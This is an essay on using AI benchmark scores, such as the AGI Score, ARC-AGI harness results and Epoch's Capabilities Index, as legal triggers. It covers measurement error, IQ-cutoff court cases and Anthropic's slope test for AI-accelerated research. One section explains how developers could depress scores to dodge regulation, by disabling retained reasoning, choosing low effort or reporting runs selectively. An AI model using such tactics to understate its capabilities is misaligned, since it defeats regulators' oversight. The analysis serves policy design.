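A more elaborate harness can include much of the human reasoning needed to solve a task. The Decoder describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had, in effect, solved the first game for the model. According to Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would allow general settings available to every customer but not harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

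ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels, which is right for a leaderboard, but people often leave out the labels when they repeat the scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55.

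A law has to specify one result, and the choice should depend on the law's purpose. Regulators need the standard harness to rank companies fairly, but they should use the adapter if they are worried about what a system might do, because the public will encounter the system with its memory on. If Astra can do something dangerous only when it retains its plans, a test that erases them won't detect it.

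That argument is hard to limit, however. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The two figures may come from different sets of games, so the harness's true effect could be smaller. The harness is open source, so anyone with access to the model can use it. If the law aims to prevent harm, there is a good case for imposing duties on Anthropic because of software that another company wrote, at least when the software is easy to get. Anthropic would reply that it can't predict what other people will build. A statute could meet both concerns by counting any harness publicly available on the date of the test.

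### The arithmetic of a near miss

Once a statute has fixed the test conditions, the remaining error is easier to estimate. Psychologists describe it with the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the "true" score. The true score is the average a system would get if graders could repeat the whole test many times under the same conditions.

Nobody is known to have measured the standard error of the AGI Score, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose each of the ten domains has a standard error of one point. The standard error of the total then depends on whether the domains' errors tend to go in the same direction:

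Standard error of the total = √(10 + 90 × r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors in any two domains. The 10 comes from the ten domains' separate errors, and the 90 comes from counting each of the 45 pairs of domains twice. If the errors are independent, r is 0, and much of the error will cancel because some domains will come out too high and others too low. The total then has a standard error of 3.2 points. If r is 0.5, the standard error is 7.4 points.

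Errors in different domains could easily be correlated. A lenient grader may be lenient in every domain, and a mode that cuts the model's thinking short may lower its scores for both reasoning and mathematics. This is separate from the debate about a general factor, which concerns correlation between the abilities themselves, because one careless grader can mismeasure two unrelated abilities.

Suppose a law has a threshold of 80% and a system scores 77%. If the errors are independent, the threshold is 0.95 standard errors above the score, and the true score has about a 17% chance of exceeding it. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the threshold is only 0.4 standard errors above the score, and the chance is about 34%.

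| Observed score | Chance that the true score is over 80%, independent errors | Same chance, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Below 1% | 9% |
| 75% | 6% | 25% |
| 77% | 17% | 34% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 94% | 75% |
| 90% | Above 99% | 91% |

These figures depend on the assumptions that errors follow a bell curve, that they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and that all true scores in the region were equally likely before the test. If a regulator already knew that very similar systems scored about 65%, the chance that a system scoring 77% is truly above the line would be lower. The bell curve also fits poorly near the ends of the scale, because a domain score can't go below zero or above ten.

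In the table, a threshold of 80% can mean an observed score of anything from about 68% to 92%, depending on the burden of proof and whether errors are correlated. If a regulator has to show only that a system is more likely than not to be over 80%, a score just above 80% is enough. If it has to be 95% sure, it needs a score of about 85% with independent errors and about 92% with correlated ones. Courts don't put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but a ban with prison terms would presumably need a standard at least as strict as 95%. If the developer instead had to be 95% sure of being under the threshold, it would need a score below about 75% with independent errors and below about 68% with correlated ones.

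None of this covers the choice of harness. If ARC Prize ran Astra a hundred times with the standard harness, the margin of error for that score might shrink to a fraction of a point, but the result with the adapter would still be far outside it.

### How courts have handled IQ cut-offs

American courts have faced a similar problem in cases where a few points on an IQ test could decide whether a state may execute someone. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, but it left the states to define the condition. The definitions in Florida, Alabama and other states included both an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulty with everyday life.

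Florida required a prisoner to have an IQ score of 70 or below before he could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Hall had seven valid scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) ruled that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including testimony about how well he copes with daily life. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, a score is best understood as a range, such as five points on either side.

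*Hall* dealt with the error in a single score but not with how to combine several scores. That question reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The test on which he scored 72 had a standard error of three points, so his true IQ could plausibly have been 69. A federal trial judge called it a close case, looked at evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled.

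The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without answering that question, which left Smith's victory in place. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. She noted that the parties accepted that no single formula was mandatory, and that none of the three experts at Smith's hearing had combined his scores mathematically. Justice Alito dissented, warning that without clear rules these cases would become "little more than battles of experts". He listed three acceptable methods: a statistical composite of the scores, the median, or an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster.

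The choice is difficult because the margin of error depends on how strongly the tests' errors correlate. Smith's five scores average 74.6. In a rough calculation, if every test had a standard error of three points and the errors were independent, a 95% interval for his true IQ would run from about 72 to 77, safely above 70. If the errors correlated at 0.5, it would run from about 70 to 79. (Psychologists use a more elaborate composite than a simple average.) The majority in *Hall* explained that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly, which is a reason to take correlation seriously.

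The justices also disagreed about the likely direction of the error. Alito cited research suggesting that a person's higher scores are usually more accurate, because tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score while little can raise it. Sotomayor cited a professional association's view that when every score is near the boundary, the true score may be lower still.

Alito's reasoning is only partly helpful for AI. A poor harness or a short time limit can hide an ability, so the higher of two honestly obtained scores is often the better guide to what a system can do. But an AI score can also be too high, because a developer may have trained on the questions or built a harness around them. A regulator should give more weight to a high score only after checking for both.

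Alito was also right to criticise a lower court's 2023 reliance on the bottom of the error range for Smith's lowest score. The equivalent rule for AI would impose duties if the top of any grader's error range reached the threshold. If a system's true score is 70%, the threshold is 80% and the standard error is 3.2 points, one grader has about an 11% chance of producing a 95% interval that reaches 80%. With ten independent graders, the chance that at least one does is about 70%, so the system would probably trigger the duties simply because more people had tested it.

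These cases don't bind a legislature writing rules for AI, because they rest on the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. An execution also can't be undone, which is a strong reason to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. If an AI rule only requires a developer to file a report, a legislature could reasonably give the benefit of the doubt to the public instead. Either side could still use the reasoning in *Hall*. A developer at 81% could argue that its system is probably no different from one at 79%, and a regulator could use the same argument against a developer at 79%.

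### Who gains from a high or a low score

AI companies currently want high scores. OpenAI investigated Sol's 7.8% because the score looked too low, and it found a flaw in the test conditions. It had much less reason to look for a flaw that made the score too high.

If a legal trigger rewarded low scores, a developer could lower a score by reversing OpenAI's advice for raising one. Turning off retained reasoning and compaction drops Sol's score from 38.3% back to 13.3% without any change to the model. A developer could also choose a low reasoning effort, which took Astra's score down to 17.5% on the standard harness.

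A developer that wants its model to fail could also report results selectively. Suppose again that the pass mark is 90% on 100 questions, and that the model answers 92% correctly in the long run. It should pass, and it will fail only about 18% of the time. But if the developer can run the test ten times in private, it has about an 86% chance of getting at least one failure to send to the regulator.

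Courts faced the same temptation in the IQ cases. In *Moore v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2017, a state court had noted that a prisoner facing execution had a motive to score badly, and concluded that his true IQ was probably in the upper part of the error range. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, ruling that a court couldn't use facts about the individual to narrow the test's margin of error. If regulators followed the same principle, they couldn't raise a developer's score on the suspicion that it had held back. They would have to design the test to prevent developers from holding back.

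Graders have interests as well. A testing company that depends on developers for work may be reluctant to trigger expensive duties for its clients, while a rival or a campaign group may want to trigger them. Each side could then commission its own AGI Score. People with a stake in the result aren't necessarily wrong, but they are less suitable as a public authority. Aguilera Briones makes this point about standards, and it applies equally to graders.

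### Reducing the error

A fixed protocol would remove much of the discretion. It should specify the exact model version, reasoning effort, harness, tools and number of runs, and require the developer to disclose every run. The regulator, not the developer, should choose the settings. For a safety rule, a sensible default is the strongest configuration the developer sells or uses internally.

ARC Prize's testing policy is a useful example. Its code is public, and a configuration file records the model, the reasoning level and the limit on text. Tools are off unless the file enables them. Staff with a financial or professional interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it, and sponsors can't delay a result. An outside academic panel reviews the methods, but not each score.

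The policy also has gaps that a court would notice. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs, and it uses a single run, which can't show how much a score varies by chance. It caps the cost of an official run at $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. A non-profit can make an exception for an important model, but if a regulator did that, the developer's lawyers would ask what other rules it had set aside.

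Using several independent graders helps if they make different mistakes. In the example with correlated errors, the total has a standard error of 7.4 points. If all of that error comes from the graders and from chance, averaging four independent gradings halves it to 3.7. But if the shared part comes from a test harness that all four use, averaging reduces the error only to about 7.2. A regulator should therefore vary the test conditions as well as the graders, and it should assign the graders itself so that a developer can't choose a lenient one.

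Before any law took effect, a regulator could ask five teams to score the same model without seeing one another's results, then publish all 47 marks from each team. Aguilera Briones, who worked alone, says that the framework in that paper still needs a comparison between graders. The AGI Score needs one at least as much. If the five totals were 76%, 77%, 77%, 78% and 79%, a threshold of 80% would be workable for most systems. If they ranged from 60% to 90%, the legislature would know to choose a different measure or write much tighter instructions.

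Regulators should also publish an interval with every score, along with the results under any other harness they tried. The statute should specify which part of the interval counts and who has the burden of proof. When the interval includes the threshold, the regulator could follow *Hall* and consider other evidence, such as a direct test of the danger the law is meant to prevent. Graduated bands would also reduce the effect of a small error, which would usually move a developer by only one band.

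## Using an open-ended benchmark index instead of a percentage

A model gets the same ten points on the AGI Score whether it solves contest problems or proves century-old conjectures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a general score with no upper limit, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer on 1 September 2026, scores 162. These scores aren't percentages, and no score on the index means "AGI".

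Unlike the AGI Score, the ECI has a steady supply of results. Epoch's ranking covered 198 models in June 2026, according to ProPakistani.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so models from different years often have few tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results, so simple averages would have compared models on different sets of tests.

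The researchers, from Epoch and Google DeepMind, adapted a method from education. Item response theory (IRT) lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, by estimating the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. The ECI estimates three quantities:

- C, a model's capability, which becomes its ECI
- D, a benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C
- α (alpha), a benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores on it rise with capability

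Expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

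Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy one, model Z only the hard one, and model Y both. The scale needs a starting point, so let the easy benchmark's difficulty be 120.

1. X scores 50% on the easy benchmark. Its capability therefore equals the difficulty, 120.
2. Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The curve gives 88% when α(C − D) is 2, so Y is 20 points above the benchmark, at 140.
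3. Y scores 27% on the hard benchmark. The curve gives 27% when α(C − D) is −1, so the hard benchmark is 10 points above Y, at 150.
4. Z scores 73% on the hard benchmark. The curve gives 73% when α(C − D) is 1, so Z is 10 points above the benchmark, at 160.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 50% | Not taken (expected: 5%) |
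| Y | 140 | 88% | 27% |
| Z | 160 | Not taken (expected: 98%) | 73% |

Z scores 40 points higher than X, although they never took the same test, so the comparison depends entirely on Y. If Y's developer had trained it on the hard benchmark's questions and Y had scored 50% on that benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would have fallen to 140. Z's index score would then have dropped to 150, even though its answers were the same.

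Epoch's actual calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. Many models were tested on several benchmarks, so one bad result distorts the scores less than in this example. But each model's score still depends partly on how other companies' models performed.

The example also shows why a saturated benchmark, one on which models already score close to 100%, adds little information. Suppose Z's successor has a capability of 170. Its expected score on the easy benchmark is 99%, one percentage point above Z's, which is one more correct answer on a 100-question test. Its expected score on the hard benchmark is 88%, 15 points above Z's.

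Epoch AI's 2025 data follow this pattern. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, so that test could measure little later progress. On a practice version of AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-5's successors have little room to improve on that score, but they have more room on FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems on which GPT-5 scored only 25%.

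### The data, the fit and the leading scores

By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch uses its own tests and the leaderboards to limit that bias.

The formula fits the data fairly well for something so simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports an average R², the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for, of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers calculated them from the same results they used to fit the curves.

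They also compared their capability estimates with measurements that were not used in the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers used about 60% of METR's models to work out the relationship and the rest to test it. The combined index predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data.

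Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026 include a 90% interval for each model. The table lists the four highest-scoring models and some older or cheaper ones for comparison.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
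| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 130.0 | None |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

These figures predate GPT-6 Astra. The software company Improvado reports that Astra later scored higher on Epoch's index than Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5.

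A threshold of 162 would have covered Fable 5 and exempted the next three models, but the four models' intervals overlap so much that their order could easily be wrong. Fable 5's interval is more than six points wide, which equals over five months of progress, since the leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Some intervals are much wider. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

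The intervals also leave out some important sources of error. They don't show how the scores would differ if Epoch had chosen different kinds of benchmark, or if every tester had used a better harness.

### What a point means

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 1,000 to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave every expected score the same. Epoch therefore has to choose the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a different scale, with zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. GPT-5's capability on that scale is 2.65.

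The 20 points between 130 and 150 are the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which were released 14 months apart. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. A threshold of 170 would mean a system as far above GPT-5 on the index as GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A court could apply that threshold, but few legislators would know what a system that reached it could do.

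Time horizons make the index's scores more concrete. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, a model scoring 170 could handle tasks about 16 times as long as GPT-5 could, but the index's formula doesn't guarantee that it will hold.

Epoch intends the scale to be linear, so that a jump from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a serious problem for rules that use the gap between scores or how fast they rise. It matters much less for a single fixed cut-off, because stretching the top half of the scale would change the threshold's number but not which models exceed it.

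### Placing people on the scale

A human reference point would make the index easier to use in a law about human-level AI. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026). The lab collected human scores from earlier studies and entered groups of people in the database as if they were models. It used the original paper's scale, re-estimated with its own data.

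| Group | Capability | Position relative to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Overtaken in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

If a law set the level of a human expert at an ECI of 145, about the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models would have passed it in 2025, yet companies still employ experts. The lab warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and prolonged work of real jobs, and that its results apply only to technical and scientific questions.

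The human data are also sparse, with only two to four results for most groups. The top performers in the table are the best player of an image-based geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The skilled generalists' score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, comes from one computer-science PhD student.

People and models find different things difficult, which is a deeper problem for the index. To rank groups of people sensibly, the lab had to drop eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles. With those eight included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans but hard for AI, and doing well on those raises an index score a lot. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests and scored 22% on one of them, GPQA Diamond.

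A single ranking cannot fit results in which most people beat a model at simple puzzles but lose to it at chemistry. The lab later estimated four capabilities for each test-taker instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with software tools, and older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted missing scores much better. In its late August 2026 estimates, the leading models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and roughly level with skilled generalists on long tasks.

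On abstract puzzles, the lab's answer depended on which run of the calculation it used. Six of ten runs put the leading models above the average person but below experts, while the other four put them below the average person. Both sets fitted the scores equally well. Only 6% of the possible results existed, and the lab had to add assumptions to produce even these estimates, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. A prosecutor couldn't use evidence like this to prove that a system "exceeds an average adult".

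### Claudiness

AI models also differ from one another in ways that a single score doesn't show. Scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks correlate fairly well but not perfectly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first sum gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and captured about half of the variation.

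The second sum is called the Claudiness pattern because a colleague looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern was only borderline significant compared with random data, so it could be partly noise, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding.

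Epoch describes two possible explanations for the dominant first dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer can't improve a model at one task without improving it at others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies pay to improve them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world.

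A legal trigger based on the index would work much better if a low score ruled out exceptional skill at any single dangerous task. But Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general ECI doesn't, and it can cover models that have no general score. It would be a better starting point for a rule about cyberattacks.

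### What a law would have to freeze

ProPakistani reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 160 in June 2026. By 1 September its score was 161.7. Epoch estimates all the scores jointly, so new results can shift a model's score even if its own data haven't changed. If a law had set a threshold of 161, OpenAI could have gone from having no duties under it to having all of them overnight. Scores can also fall. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data.

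Changes in method can have larger effects. In 2025 Epoch gave separate scores to different reasoning settings of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with it. Epoch now publishes one score per model, and Sonnet 4.5's score was 146.9 in September 2026.

A statute therefore has to name a particular version of the index, including the code, the data and the rules for combining a model's results. Epoch's code is public, so a regulator could keep its own copy.

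The statute also has to fix the anchor models, because Epoch says it may revisit its two calibration points. Even if Epoch keeps them, new data can change the estimated distance between them, which changes the size of every point. The effect is larger for thresholds further from the anchors. Suppose a model scores 170, and new results increase the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%. The gap still counts as 20 points, so the model's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 20 points to 19 and its score falls to 169.

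The list of benchmarks is the hardest part of the index to fix in a statute. If the statute fixes the benchmarks along with their difficulties and slopes, a court can calculate a new model's score from that model's results alone, but the index would then have the ceiling it was meant to avoid. If the list stays open, whoever chooses the new tests can move the threshold, which is also a drawback of ARC-AGI's successive versions.

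The law would also have to name a publisher, because the same method can produce different scores. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile of Epoch. Without a named publisher, a developer could choose whichever version gave the lower score.

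Epoch is an obvious candidate, but some developers might question its independence. Google DeepMind funded the original research, two of its staff co-wrote the paper, and Google's models appear in the rankings. Epoch says the index is its own independent product and that it holds full rights to it. A legislature would still want a rule on funding before giving a private organisation this much influence over companies' legal duties.

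People who bet on the index have already had to deal with revisions. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* normally uses the latest official scores, but if a revision changes what the scores mean, the person who settles the bets may adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous. That discretion is acceptable in a betting market, but a developer's prison term shouldn't depend on it.

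One solution is to freeze a version of the index for a fixed period, say two years, and then replace it through a public procedure. The regulator would score the same models on the old and new versions and convert the threshold. If the old threshold was 165 and models near it averaged 163 on the new version, the threshold would become 163. Some models would still move across the threshold because the versions would never agree perfectly, so the law should also specify that a change of version alone can't impose duties on an existing model.

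A developer might also avoid getting a score at all by withholding access until release and publishing very few results. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%. An extremely capable model might fail this condition without any evasion by its developer, because it scores above 90% on nearly everything. The ECI's formula has no maximum, but in practice its hardest benchmarks limit what it can measure. A law would need to require testing before release and treat a model that scores too high to be rated as having crossed the threshold.

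### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes a simpler alternative. Its Intelligence Index averages the results of a selected set of tests, and the company issues a new version when it changes the set. An average is easier to check than the ECI because a court would need only the model's own results and the weights, and no other company's model could affect the score. But every model has to take the same tests, and the score can't exceed 100.

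Revisions also cause larger jumps. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 61 points after its release in July 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Improvado reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for the lead at 53 in September. The best available models very probably did not get worse over the summer, so the likely explanation is a change in the tests. A law with a threshold of 60 "on the current version" would have covered Opus 5 in July and no model in September.

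## Using the speed of progress on an index as the trigger

A legislature could also base the trigger on how fast the scores of a company's models rise, rather than on how high they are. The main reason to do so is fear of a feedback loop, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. Nobody knows what score a model would need to start such a loop, but once one began, the leading models' scores should rise faster. A law could therefore impose duties when the yearly rise doubles, whatever the score.

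### Testing whether an acceleration would show up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by Epoch and Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether a speed-up in progress could be detected, using synthetic data in which the exact time of the speed-up was known.

1. They made up a set of models (600 over ten years, in one example) whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the benchmarks kept rising at the old rate.
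2. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and threw out scores close to 0% or 100%.
3. They estimated every model's capability from those scores alone, as they do with real models.
4. They fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time and let the computer choose the date where the slope changes (the breakpoint). If the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a set threshold, they counted an acceleration.

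The method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months when all the models sped up and random noise was moderate. Larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect. The amount of noise mattered much more, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raises many false alarms. When the researchers simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a regulator applies the method to 100 separate periods, and progress really doubles in ten of them. Even if the method catches all ten, it will raise about 34 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in four will be real. The researchers call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

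On real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. Adding older models to the data lowered the figure to about 1.7. They think the spread of reasoning models probably explains the faster progress, although the estimated break came some months before the first such model. A law with a threshold of 1.9 would have imposed duties because companies had found a better way to train models, not because AI had taken over the research.

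### Anthropic's internal index

As of December 2026, Anthropic is the only developer known to use a slope in its own safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling it. Anthropic introduced a slope test for the second condition in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model.)

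The test uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's private version of the index, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data. Anthropic drew the trend through only the Claude models that had set a new company record, which left few points. It then tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the breakpoint.

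A summary of the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the slopes behind those two ratios. Progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Claude Opus 4.6. The last slope is so steep because the line after the break depends on two models released about two months apart. With that gap, each point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes the yearly slope by about six points. If its true score were 2.7 points lower, at the bottom of the 95% interval Anthropic published in June, the ratio would be a little over 3 instead of 4.3.

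A law that imposed duties when the speed of progress doubled would have covered Anthropic with one choice of breakpoint and exempted it with another, even though the models and test results were the same.

Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in the measure. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few were useful for estimating its score precisely. Anthropic also recalculated the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and models. It described the ratio as relatively stable, but concluded a few pages later that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method, so lawyers on both sides of a case could quote the same card in support of their arguments.

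### Why Anthropic didn't attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic presented the slope as a way to rule out the danger that AI was speeding up progress. It reasoned that AI can't have sped up progress if progress in general hasn't sped up, and that if it has, someone needs to find out why. Anthropic concluded that human research explained the bend and gave four reasons, some stronger than others.

The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people who made the advances told Anthropic that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that it can't support this claim publicly because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

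Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own development, so the bend could only reflect help from earlier models. This isn't very reassuring, because if earlier models had caused the bend, a weaker model would already have crossed the threshold.

The third reason comes from a staff survey, in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that the overall speed of progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress follows a simple power law, a fourfold gain in productivity would therefore speed it up by only about 30%. METR later suspected that the employees had overestimated their gains, which would make the true effect even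 smaller.

Anthropic followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

The slope played a fairly small part in the decision. The main factor was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees, watched how they worked, and concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

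### Following the slope through later models

If AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new model should have landed further above the old trend than the last. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the possibility of a lasting acceleration, and a comment on it quotes Anthropic's figures from later in April. The old trend rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, but the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above it.

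In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was above the old trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as evidence against a feedback loop. In July, Claude Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By 1 September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had decided that the April jump was probably a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

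It therefore took almost five months and several releases to interpret one bend, and the data still allowed another reading. In the September figures, Mythos 5 scored 159.5. At the old rate, a model released about three months later would score about 163, and at double that rate about 166. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, which fits the old rate better, but its 95% interval ran from 158.2 to 169.0 and included both. (The two models probably share some of their error, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that interval suggests.)

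Anthropic recalculates all the scores for each card, which can also change the apparent speed of progress.

| Model | AECI in the June card | July card | 1 September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not released | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not released | Not released | 162.0 |

Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between June and September, although the model hadn't changed. Comparing Mythos 5.1's September score with Mythos 5's June score gives a gain of 0.7 points, or about 3 a year. Using the September scores for both models gives a gain of 2.5 points, or about 10 a year. Anthropic notes that such revisions are well within its margins of error, but the rate of progress is calculated from small differences between scores, so even a minor revision to a score can change the rate substantially.

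Anthropic's August risk report described signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company still judged that the pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again reported no sustained doubling due to AI, but added that the company's indicators lag, so it would have trouble measuring a very recent acceleration.

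The dispute continued in November. On the 5th, METR published an assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card and accused the company of "gaslighting" readers about automated research.

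### Why a slope makes a poor legal trigger

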